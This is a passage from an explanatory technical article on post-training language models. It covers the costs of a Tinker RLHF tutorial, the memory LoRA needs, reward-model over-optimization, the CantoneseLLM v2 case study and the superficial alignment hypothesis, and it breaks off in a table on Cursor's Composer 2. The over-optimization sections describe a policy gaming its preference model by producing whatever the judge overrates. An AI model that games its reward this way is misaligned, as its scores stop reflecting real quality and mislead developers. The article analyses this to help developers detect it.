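Suppose answer A wins all six of its comparisons, B wins four, C two and D none, so their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. According to Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, Tinker subtracts the group's average, which is 0.5 here. The resulting advantages are 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, so training makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable. Like NVIDIA's REINFORCE, this method needs no value function. The learning rate is only 10⁻⁵ because these updates are noisier than SFT updates.

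The average reward in such a tournament is always 0.5, even if all four answers are terrible, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. The tutorial therefore measures a separate win rate by having the preference model compare the policy's answers with answers from 256 held-out HHH comparisons.

SFT and preference model training take about 20 minutes together, and 40 steps of reinforcement learning take about an hour. The short run therefore lasts roughly an hour and a half. A full pass over the HHH prompts takes about 15 hours.

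### What the run costs

Tinker charges by the token. In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed prices for Qwen3.5-9B-Base of $0.30 per million tokens read, $0.807 per million written and $1.463 per million trained on. The tutorial gives no token counts, so the estimate below assumes 300 tokens for each No Robots conversation and each HHH comparison. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 150 tokens per prompt and 200 per answer.

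| Part of the short run | Million tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.9 | $1.463 | $4 |
| Training the preference model | 48.3 | $1.463 | $71 |
| Reading the prompts | 6.1 | $0.30 | $2 |
| Writing 40,960 answers | 8.2 | $0.807 | $7 |
| Making 122,880 judgements | 67.6 | $0.30 | $20 |
| Updating the policy | 14.3 | $1.463 | $21 |
| Total | | | $125 |

More than half of the bill is for the preference model, which a developer can reuse in later runs. A full pass of reinforcement learning would bring the total to about $860. Longer answers raise the cost quickly because Tinker charges to write, judge and train on them. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning would cost about 3.7 times as much.

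A much larger model doesn't necessarily cost more, because Thinking Machines prices mixture-of-experts models by the number of parameters they use for each token, which is only some of the total. Its own Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, and the same token counts would cost about $129. It is already instruction-tuned, so a developer could probably skip the SFT stage.

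Prices change often. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) listed a sampling price of $1.995 from July 17 for the instruct version of the 9B model, two and a half times the November price. New users received $150 in free credit at the time, enough for one short run under these assumptions.

### Why RLHF needs so much memory

PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the reference model, which is the fixed starting model used for the KL penalty. Training changes only the policy and the value model.

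At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB to store. Training also requires a 2-byte gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction to change it. The standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages of past gradients, and training usually keeps a more precise copy of each parameter too. These three numbers take 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB.

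| Network | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state and precise copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 18 GB | 18 GB | 108 GB | 144 GB |
| Value model | 18 GB | 18 GB | 108 GB | 144 GB |
| Reference model | 18 GB | – | – | 18 GB |
| Reward model | 18 GB | – | – | 18 GB |
| All four | 72 GB | 36 GB | 216 GB | 324 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the four networks need at least five H100s, not counting the memory for intermediate results during training. Lower precision would reduce the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimum of 560 GB for fully tuning one 70-billion-parameter model, or 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16. With LoRA, the guide's figure is 145 GB, just above the 140 GB that the weights alone occupy.

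### How LoRA works

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A.

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of the correction, and α is a constant that scales it. The feed-forward part of each layer in Qwen3.5-9B-Base has matrices that turn 4,096 numbers into 12,288, according to Qwen's model page. At the tutorial's rank of 64, A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 64 numbers and B expands those 64 into 12,288 corrections to the output. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction starts at zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

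The full matrix has 4,096 × 12,288 = 50,331,648 parameters. A and B together have 64 × (4,096 + 12,288) = 1,048,576, about 2% as many. Each of the model's 32 layers has three matrices of this size, so the feed-forward parts contribute about 101 million trained parameters. Training these takes 1.6 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The attention parts add to this total.

In the Tinker run, the policy and the preference model are both corrections to the same base model, so they can share one 18 GB copy of the frozen weights. The run has no value model, and it uses no reference model because the tutorial sets no KL penalty. The run could therefore fit on a single H100 with room left for the intermediate results. Sharing the weights also makes a hosted service economical, since many customers can use one copy of a base model while each trains a separate small correction.

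LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory. Fully training a weight matrix takes three calculations of about equal size: the output, the gradient passed back to earlier layers, and the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller calculation, so slightly more than two thirds of the work remains.

### Can LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models, trying a range of learning rates for each. In SFT on Tülu 3's data and on a set of reasoning examples, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA did too at first, but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came later at higher ranks. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer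 who reuses the learning rate from a full run may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

Many earlier projects applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, as the method's inventors had recommended. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this did worse than applying it to the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of trained parameters.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a rank of 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues' explanation is that SFT learns from every token of an example, while this kind of reinforcement learning gets one reward for a whole answer. If each reward carries about one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that information. By the same estimate, the 40,960 answers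 in the short Tinker run need far less capacity than rank 64 provides.

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so results from others are stronger evidence. Hugging Face repeated the reinforcement learning test with its own 3-billion-parameter model. Its guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that the reward curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning matched and that LoRA used much less memory. Both tests rewarded correct answers to math problems, so neither was RLHF. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment that aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama with human preferences, where PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

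Some evidence also supports LoRA when the training signal is richer. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on its own attempts with guidance at every token, LoRA reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on a mathematics competition with about a third of the memory. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about half a problem and could easily be chance.

LoRA has clearer limits when a model has a lot to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes experiments on code and mathematics in which LoRA with ranks of 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, both in instruction tuning and in continued pre-training. A rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. A developer who needs to add a language or a large body of knowledge may therefore need full fine-tuning, which Tinker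 does not offer.

The tutorial's batch size may also be too large. Schulman and colleagues found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank doesn't help. Hugging Face recommends batches smaller than 32, while the tutorial uses 256 in every stage. The larger batch saves time, but a smaller one is worth trying for SFT when adapting the recipe.

SFT settings can't simply be reused for reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA corrections during training on mathematics in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning concentrated the change in a few directions at every learning rate, while SFT at moderate rates spread it over more. In a simplified mathematical model, they traced this concentration to subtracting the group's average reward, which also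 made low learning rates the better choice. Tinker subtracts the average in the same way, and the tutorial's learning rate for reinforcement learning is a twentieth of the one for SFT.

### A 98% win rate from a doubtful judge

The win rate starts at about 45% and reaches roughly 70% after 40 steps, although it can end anywhere from 65% to 80%. In longer runs it reaches about 93% by step 60 and levels off around 98% after some 200 steps. The preference model that supplies the reward also determines the win rate, so these figures show that the policy has learned to produce responses that this model rates highly. People might rate them differently.

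The preference model's loss begins at about 7, falls to 0.7 within 40 steps and ends near 0.55. Most of that drop comes from learning to answer with an A or a B. At a loss of 7, the base model gives the correct letter a probability of about 0.1%, because it hasn't yet learned that one of the two letters should come next. Guessing between them at random gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so only the drop from 0.69 to 0.55 reflects what the model learns about human preferences.

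If the model's probabilities are reliable, a loss of 0.55 means it picks the answer that people preferred between 60% and 76% of the time. Its accuracy is 76% if it is equally confident about every pair, and 60% if it is certain about a fifth of them and guesses the rest. InstructGPT's reward model was right about 70% of the time, so a loss of 0.55 is fairly normal. Even a perfect judge would have a loss of about 0.44 if Anthropic's labellers were right 84% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers.

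A 98% win rate is surprising with a judge like this. If the judge made random mistakes on 30% of pairs, even a policy that always wrote the better answer would win only 70% of the time. The policy's answers may be so much better than the old ones in HHH that the judge rarely gets them wrong. The policy may also have learned to produce whatever the judge overrates. Both may be true, and the win rate alone can't show how much each contributed. Even if the policy's answers really were better 98% of the time, that would be a modest achievement, since the competing answers came from much older models.

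The tutorial's one sample comparison is inconclusive. Asked what matters most when learning a programming language, the base model recommends learning the syntax, practising and understanding the underlying computer science, then generates a follow-up question from the user and starts answering it. The tuned model stops after two sentences, both about considering what the language will be used for. It behaves more like an assistant, but its advice is less detailed. SFT alone could have taught it to stop, and the tutorial doesn't show the SFT model's answer.

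The starting model may not have been a pure base model either. Its page describes the weights as "pre-trained only" but lists the training stage as both pre-training and post-training. On the Qwen model's discussion page, a developer asked whether it had already been trained on instructions or chats. If it had, some of the tuned model's good behaviour came from Alibaba's training.

### Over-optimization

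The tutorial's rising win rate may hide over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then trained a policy against each small model. During policy training, the scores from the small models kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

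For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors catch up with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true gain peaks at 1.8 when d = e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. At a divergence of 64, the gain has shrunk to 1.3, and beyond about 148 the policy is worse than it was before training. Developers don't know α and β in advance, so they can find the peak only by measuring quality during the run.

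DPO also has this problem, even though it uses no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better policies. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The threshold may be lower now because today's starting models encode far more knowledge, but this result is still a reason to be wary of very small preference datasets.

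An imperfect judge doesn't always make a policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same number of points to every answer. Training against it does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly, even though its scores are wrong. Errors matter when they affect the answers that training makes more common.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed this mathematically. When a judge ranked the best answers in reverse order, the policy looked acceptable while it stayed near its starting point, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. When the judge ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly and misjudged the rest, training still went almost as well as with a perfect judge. This is a problem for the tutorial because its preference model learned from pairs of answers by older models. As the Qwen policy improves,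 the preference model increasingly has to choose between answers better than any it learned from.

Buying more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the true gain can be at most about

σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(pM) ) ).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and ln(pM) sets the limit. Once K exceeds ln(pM), moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimization.

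If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to HHH's 161,000 raises the limit by only 22%. The extra data helps more when p is smaller. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, with NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold judge. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. However, they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection does, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact KL divergence at which to stop a run. It does fit NVIDIA's experience with HelpSteer3, where eight times as much data brought no measurable benefit.

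### When to stop and whom to ask

Early stopping is the easiest remedy. The tutorial stops after 40 steps to save time, but this also limits the damage from a bad preference model. A developer who continues to step 200 should save the policy every 10 or 20 steps and choose among the saved versions using something other than the preference model. The tutorial's settings save the policy only every 100 steps and at the end, which is too seldom when the win rate can go from 70% to 93% in 20 steps.

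The tutorial omits the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. Tinker sets the penalty to zero by default, although Thinking Machines recommends starting at 0.05 and warns that without a penalty the model may exploit flaws in the reward, lose general abilities or become repetitive. Adding one to the short run would require running every answer through the starting model, which would cost about $4 at the price for input text.

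Researchers disagree about how much the penalty achieves. Gao and colleagues found that it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the score at a given distance. They cautioned that other settings might give a different result. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty remained stable on small open models, while a method without a reference model was fragile and over-optimized badly at one model size. A small penalty adds little overhead, so it is reasonable to include one by default, but the answers still need to be checked.

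That check should come from an independent judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements along with safety tests and adversarial prompts. For a run of this size, a few people could compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one from the SFT model and one from a later version of the policy, without knowing which model wrote which. At two minutes a pair, this takes less than seven hours, and the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the later policy's win rate is 98% when the preference model judges and 55% when people do, the policy has mostly learned to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

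A public reward model trained on other data, such as one of NVIDIA's, is a cheaper way to narrow down the saved versions first. It may share some of the preference model's biases, especially toward long answers. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* includes ready-made tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, which can be used to check for losses in older abilities.

If the judges disagree, the developer can have people label some of the policy's latest answers and retrain the preference model on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but that each round brings a smaller gain. Each round also adds the cost of human labels, which would soon exceed the $125 computing bill.

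### Renting the chips directly

A developer can do the same training with open-source software on their own or rented GPUs. Hugging Face's TRL library supports LoRA for both SFT and reinforcement learning, though the developer would have to write the pairwise tournament as a custom reward. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* lists another hosted service that charges by the token.

Huynh estimates that SFT of an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.09 per million tokens on a rented A100, compared with $0.40 on Tinker in July 2026. Huynh's company, Beam, rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in the comparison. The estimate also assumes that the GPU is always busy. Developers pay for a rented GPU even while they fix errors, but they pay Tinker only for tokens. Huynh estimates that renting becomes cheaper than Tinker above 40–50% sustained use.

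Even a large percentage saving isn't worth much on one short run. If renting a chip cut the $125 bill to $25, the engineer's time to set up the software could easily cost more than the $100 saved. Rented chips make more sense for a company that repeats the training every week, needs full fine-tuning, or has rules against sending its data to an outside service.

Thinking Machines also decides which models Tinker offers. On June 12, 2026, it retired all of Tinker's Llama models and several Qwen ones, including Qwen3-8B-Base, which its *Model Deprecations* recommends replacing with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A developer who has downloaded the trained weights can keep using them. But a LoRA correction works only with the model it was trained on, so improving the product on Tinker after that model is retired means training again from a different one. The developer can reuse the preference data and the independent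 tests, so both are worth storing outside the service.

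## CantoneseLLM v2: adapting a model to Cantonese

CantoneseLLM v2 is a pair of open-weight language models that reason and answer in Cantonese. InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and Nemotron all started from models that were fluent in English, so their makers could concentrate on how the models used it. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but written Cantonese is scarce because people in Hong Kong do most of their formal writing in a standard Chinese based on Mandarin. Mandarin and Cantonese are not mutually intelligible, and text converted mechanically from one to the other often sounds wrong.

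*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how a team of four adapted two of Alibaba's base models to Cantonese. Qwen3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30 billion but uses about 3 billion for each token. The team members come from Kyushu University, the Education University of Hong Kong, the developer group hon9kon9ize, and the companies Votee AI and Beever AI.

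### Five stages of training

Preference tuning was the fourth of five stages. The scores below are averages over HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests covering general knowledge, academic and professional subjects, Hong Kong culture and the Cantonese language. The hours are for Google's TPU chips in the first stage and Nvidia H100s in the rest.

| Stage | Training data | 8B: hours | 8B: score | 30B: hours | 30B: score |
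|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own instruct model | – | – | 67.36 | – | 76.30 |
| Continued pre-training | 784 million tokens | 103 | – | 199 | – |
| Merging | None | 0 | 69.51 | 0 | 74.36 |
| SFT | 74,865 examples | 47 | 48.99 | 107 | 61.90 |
| DPO | 12,204 pairs (8B), 14,679 pairs (30B) | 14 | 59.18 | 115 | 64.17 |
| Verifiable rewards | 7,473 problems, then 8,291 (8B) or 7,086 (30B) | 441 | 62.80 | 1,256 | 73.16 |

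The team used continued pre-training to teach the models about Hong Kong and Cantonese vocabulary. They could gather only 784 million suitable tokens, compared with 200 billion for the version of Llama adapted to South-East Asian languages. Cantonese web pages supplied 5.4% of the tokens, and online fiction, the only source of long passages in Cantonese, supplied 17%. About a fifth of the text was English, to keep the models from losing what they had already learned. The 8B base model improved from 61.1% to 66.3% on Hong Kong culture and gained two points on average. The 30B model gained less than one point. Training it more aggressively made it better at predicting the training text, but at the highest learning rate its average score was no better than before continued pre-training.

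The team copied the ability to follow instructions from Alibaba's instruct models by arithmetic on the weights:

new weights = continued pre-training weights + (instruct weights − base weights).

The difference in brackets is what Alibaba's post-training changed, so a developer can reuse that post-training without running any. The merged 8B model scored about two points above Alibaba's instruct version, while the merged 30B model scored about two points below its counterpart. However, the 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, and the 30B model drifted from Cantonese into Mandarin phrasing. In a word problem about duck eggs, the 8B model's script used the same character for "only" and the measure word for eggs, which are written with different characters in Hong Kong Cantonese.

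The team then used SFT to teach the models translation and reasoning in Cantonese. No Cantonese reasoning dataset existed, so they had Gemini models translate reasoning from other languages. This stage lowered the average score by 20.5 points on the 8B model and 12.5 points on the 30B model.

### Preference pairs that target a fault

After SFT, the 8B model left its reasoning block, the space for working through a problem before answering, empty in 64.5% of its answers. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without written reasoning. To keep both modes, the team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the SFT examples, and the model learned to skip it far too often. It could still reason. On the egg problem, it left the block empty but worked out the right answer step by step in its reply. The 30B model usually wrote out its reasoning, but on sample prompts the reasoning was about a tenth of its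 earlier length. On a quarter of the benchmark questions, however, its output repeated expressions of doubt until it hit the token limit.

Cheng and colleagues made their preference pairs mainly to restore the reasoning. No person labelled the pairs, so this was preference tuning without human feedback. Each SFT model wrote four answers to each of 60,850 prompts reused from the SFT data. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness of the reasoning, completeness of the answer, use of Cantonese in the reasoning, and overall quality. The team scored each answer by combining most of these ratings with the length of the answer and its reasoning, and with a language classifier's result on whether the reasoning was in Cantonese. The highest-scoring eligible answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The team also required the preferred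 answer to be longer, and dropped pairs whose scores were too close.

The developers generated two of the four answers to each prompt by asking for an extremely detailed response, which they expected to produce better answers. For the 8B model, however, Gemini rated the plain answer higher in 54% of comparisons and the detailed one higher in 20%. Labelling the detailed answers as preferred without checking would have trained the model towards the kind of answer that Gemini more often rated lower.

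DPO ran for one epoch with a β of 0.1 and a tenth of the SFT learning rate. The 8B run took 14 GPU-hours, just under a third of the SFT run, and would cost $28 at $2 per GPU-hour. The 30B run took 115 GPU-hours, more than its SFT run. The team had to spread it over 32 chips to fit both the policy and the reference model in memory.

The 8B model learned the preference quickly. After 100 of 724 steps, or 1,600 pairs, it ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and the rest of the run added 0.7 percentage points. In 88% of its pairs, only one answer included reasoning, which is an easy difference to learn. A developer who wants to correct one obvious fault may therefore need far fewer pairs than the team used.

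### What improved and what got worse

| Test | 8B before DPO | 8B after DPO | 30B before DPO | 30B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | 64.23 | 69.19 | 57.78 | 73.71 |
| General knowledge in Cantonese | 56.15 | 61.85 | 64.77 | 62.47 |
| Hong Kong culture | 47.62 | 59.52 | 69.05 | 67.86 |
| Cantonese language | 23.00 | 34.00 | 47.50 | 48.00 |
| Academic and professional | 53.97 | 71.35 | 70.29 | 68.82 |

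The 8B model improved on every test and recovered about half of what it had lost in SFT. Its reasoning block was no longer empty on any of the team's eight sample prompts. The 30B model improved mainly on general knowledge in English, where it had most often failed to stop generating. Across all the tests, the share of its answers that hit the token limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%.

Both models became worse at following formatting instructions. Benchmark answers should contain only the letter of the correct option, but compliance fell from 99% after merging to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its 84 answers did not start with a letter, so some of the losses in the table may be formatting failures. These failures were caused by the pair selection, which favored longer answers and gave no credit for following the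 prompt.

The team corrected much of this in the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can check. The reward was

language × format × (0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × style),

where style covers the length and steps of the reasoning. For a Cantonese prompt, the language factor is 1 for Cantonese, as little as 0.1 for Mandarin-style Chinese and 0 for English. A correct answer with Mandarin-style reasoning may therefore earn only 0.1, while a wrong answer in well-formed Cantonese can earn 0.5. If the team had averaged language in with the style measures, it would have counted for only an eighth of the reward, and the policy could have gained more from a correct answer than it lost by using the wrong language.

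Both finished models reason in Cantonese, but the 30B model scored below Alibaba's own instruct model in all five categories, including Hong Kong culture (65.06 against 68.65). The benefits are in translation and in the language of the reasoning, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from automatic classifiers and the eight sample prompts, so it's hard to tell how natural a native speaker would find the answers. For a developer who only needs correct answers about Hong Kong, Alibaba's instruct model is the better choice.

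### Correcting behaviour or teaching knowledge

Cheng and colleagues say their DPO stage corrects behaviour, unlike the stages that provide knowledge. The 8B model's scores on Hong Kong culture support this. They fell from 66.67 to 47.62 during SFT, then rose to 59.52 during DPO. The model itself had written every answer in the preference pairs, so DPO can't have taught it many facts about Hong Kong. More likely, the model still had most of the knowledge after SFT but had stopped doing the reasoning needed to use it.

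The team also concludes that preference pairs can't improve a model's ability to solve problems, but their experiment is weaker evidence for that. They selected pairs for length, completeness and language without checking which answers were correct. Pairs that favoured correct answers might have recovered more.

*Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. It uses a LoRA adapter of rank 512 for continued pre-training and SFT, and a separate adapter of rank 12 for DPO. The DPO stage was meant only to make the model prefer answers written entirely in Traditional Chinese to answers with the same meaning that mixed in other languages.

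Preference tuning can teach a model new knowledge when the preferred answers come from outside the model. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, tuned Llama and Gemma instruct models to teach ten African languages. For some of these languages, common pre-training collections have less than 0.01% as many documents as they have for English. The researchers collected about 195,000 dictionary entries and had Gemini 2.5 Pro use them to write tutoring conversations for SFT and the preferred answers for DPO. Small, weaker models wrote the rejected answers. SFT followed by DPO improved scores by 1.8% to 15.5%. The judge, GPT-5.2, graded teaching quality as well as accuracy, so some of the gain may be in style.

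Training a model on answers it didn't write can also harm its language. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned Norwegian through continued pre-training. One version had SFT on machine-translated answers. The other had a single pass through 1,000 English examples, followed by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers, with another language model as the judge. Five native speakers compared the two versions for fluency and preferred the second 67.5% of the time. The judge wasn't fluent in Norwegian, but it only had to understand the answers well enough to grade them. The model had learned its fluency from text by native writers, and training on its own answers preserved it. This is a strong argument for on-policy training over SFT on translated data when a language has little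 good text.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, popularized the idea that tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pre-training. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. People who compared answers to 300 prompts rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

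The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't show that RLHF is unnecessary, because the two models were built on different base models. The larger problem is that people were judging general chat, where style counts for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84% of the time. When the researchers added more mathematics examples, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

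They also tested whether SFT can teach facts, using 100 news events from after the model's pre-training data ended. After training to answer questions in several steps, a copy of the model got 27% of multi-step questions about the events right. SFT on the events raised this to 55%, although putting the relevant event in the prompt worked better, at 71%. The strong form of the hypothesis, that tuning teaches only style, is therefore wrong, at least for SFT. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits from findings that more data helps, but their tests have clear right answers.

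Later work supports a weaker form. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates out the simplest changes that tuning makes and finds that they are enough to make a model safer and less toxic. They leave a gap on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task as

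C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. The researchers tried compressed prompts, compressed training examples and LoRA corrections of various sizes. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72% on school mathematics, although none of the unadapted models they tested had scored above 30%. For Olmo 3 7B, 499 bytes raised its English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the program size needed depends on the target, since a few hundred bytes may make a model good at a task, but making it as good as possible could take far more.

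French is common in pre-training data, so these results don't mean that 499 bytes could teach a model Cantonese. Compressed by the same method, the text that Cheng and colleagues used for continued pre-training would be about 250 megabytes (784 million tokens at about 2.6 bits each). That is half a million times as much as 499 bytes, though it is only an upper limit on what their models needed. Developers can use the weaker claim that tuning needs little information when pre-training has covered the task, but a great deal when it has not.

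### Sampling the model before tuning it

A developer can find out which case applies by having the starting model answer each prompt many times. Preference tuning can make good answers more common if they turn up occasionally, but it has little to reinforce if they never do. In that case, labellers will still choose between two wrong answers, and training may then teach the model to make its mistakes more convincing.

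Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this test a theoretical basis. They prove that sampling many answers and keeping the best works only if the pre-trained model gives good answers enough probability. A model's average skill at predicting text can be a poor guide to this. If a good answer has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

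If p is 1%, 100 attempts produce at least one good answer 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time. If 100 attempts produce none, p is probably below 3%.

Cheng and colleagues ran a version of this test before the main part of their reinforcement learning. The 30B model attempted 13,225 problems, eight times each for most tasks and four times for code. It failed every attempt on 28% of the problems and passed every attempt on 18%. The team dropped both groups, because a method that compares answers to the same prompt provides no training signal when all the answers earn the same reward. Eight attempts are enough to choose training problems but not to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

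The model had much of the ability its failures suggested it lacked, but that ability was harder to draw out in Cantonese. In 40% of the coding attempts, it ran out of tokens without producing a program, but 42% of the programs it did produce were correct. On mathematics problems available in both languages, it succeeded 63% of the time in English and 38% in Cantonese.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee success. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. During REINFORCE training, other fairly good answers crowd it out, so its probability falls almost to zero before recovering, even as the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty that uses the starting model as its reference doesn't prevent this, but regularly replacing that reference with the latest policy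 does. Because the case is artificial, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Failing the test isn't fully conclusive either. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out moves that had been nearly absent. It consistently raised the share of puzzles the models solved in one attempt, but did much less for the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pre-training often improved the 16-attempt result more. Company-scale reinforcement learning may go further, but a small developer shouldn't plan on it.

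To test a model, a developer could take 20 typical prompts and add a few worked examples to each, so that the model doesn't fail just because the format is unfamiliar. Generating 100 answers to each prompt, at 300 tokens per answer, would take 600,000 tokens and cost about 50 cents at Tinker's price for a 9-billion-parameter model. An AI judge can pick the five most promising answers to each prompt, and a fluent speaker or expert can review those 100 answers in a little over three hours, at two minutes each. The reviewer should also read some of the answers the judge passed over, especially if the judge may not know the language well.

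If the model's answers are factually right but usually wrong in tone or format, preference tuning suits the problem. If only the facts are missing, supplying documents in the prompt is cheaper and probably more reliable. If even the best answers are in poor Cantonese, the developer needs more Cantonese training text or a different starting model before paying people to compare answers.

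## Cursor's Composer: rewards from the users of a product

Composer 2 is a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. It works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over dozens of steps, to carry out a single request. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has just over 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Composer runs inside Cursor's code editor, so the company can see whether people keep the model's edits or complain about them, and it trains on that behaviour. Cursor's customers therefore both supply the prompts and judge the answers, whereas OpenAI paid contractors to judge InstructGPT's answers to prompts that came mostly from its customers.

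### Choosing and preparing the base

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models that the company considered as a base.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 68.9% | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| Reconstructing a file after many edits (lower is better) | 66 | 86 | 92 |
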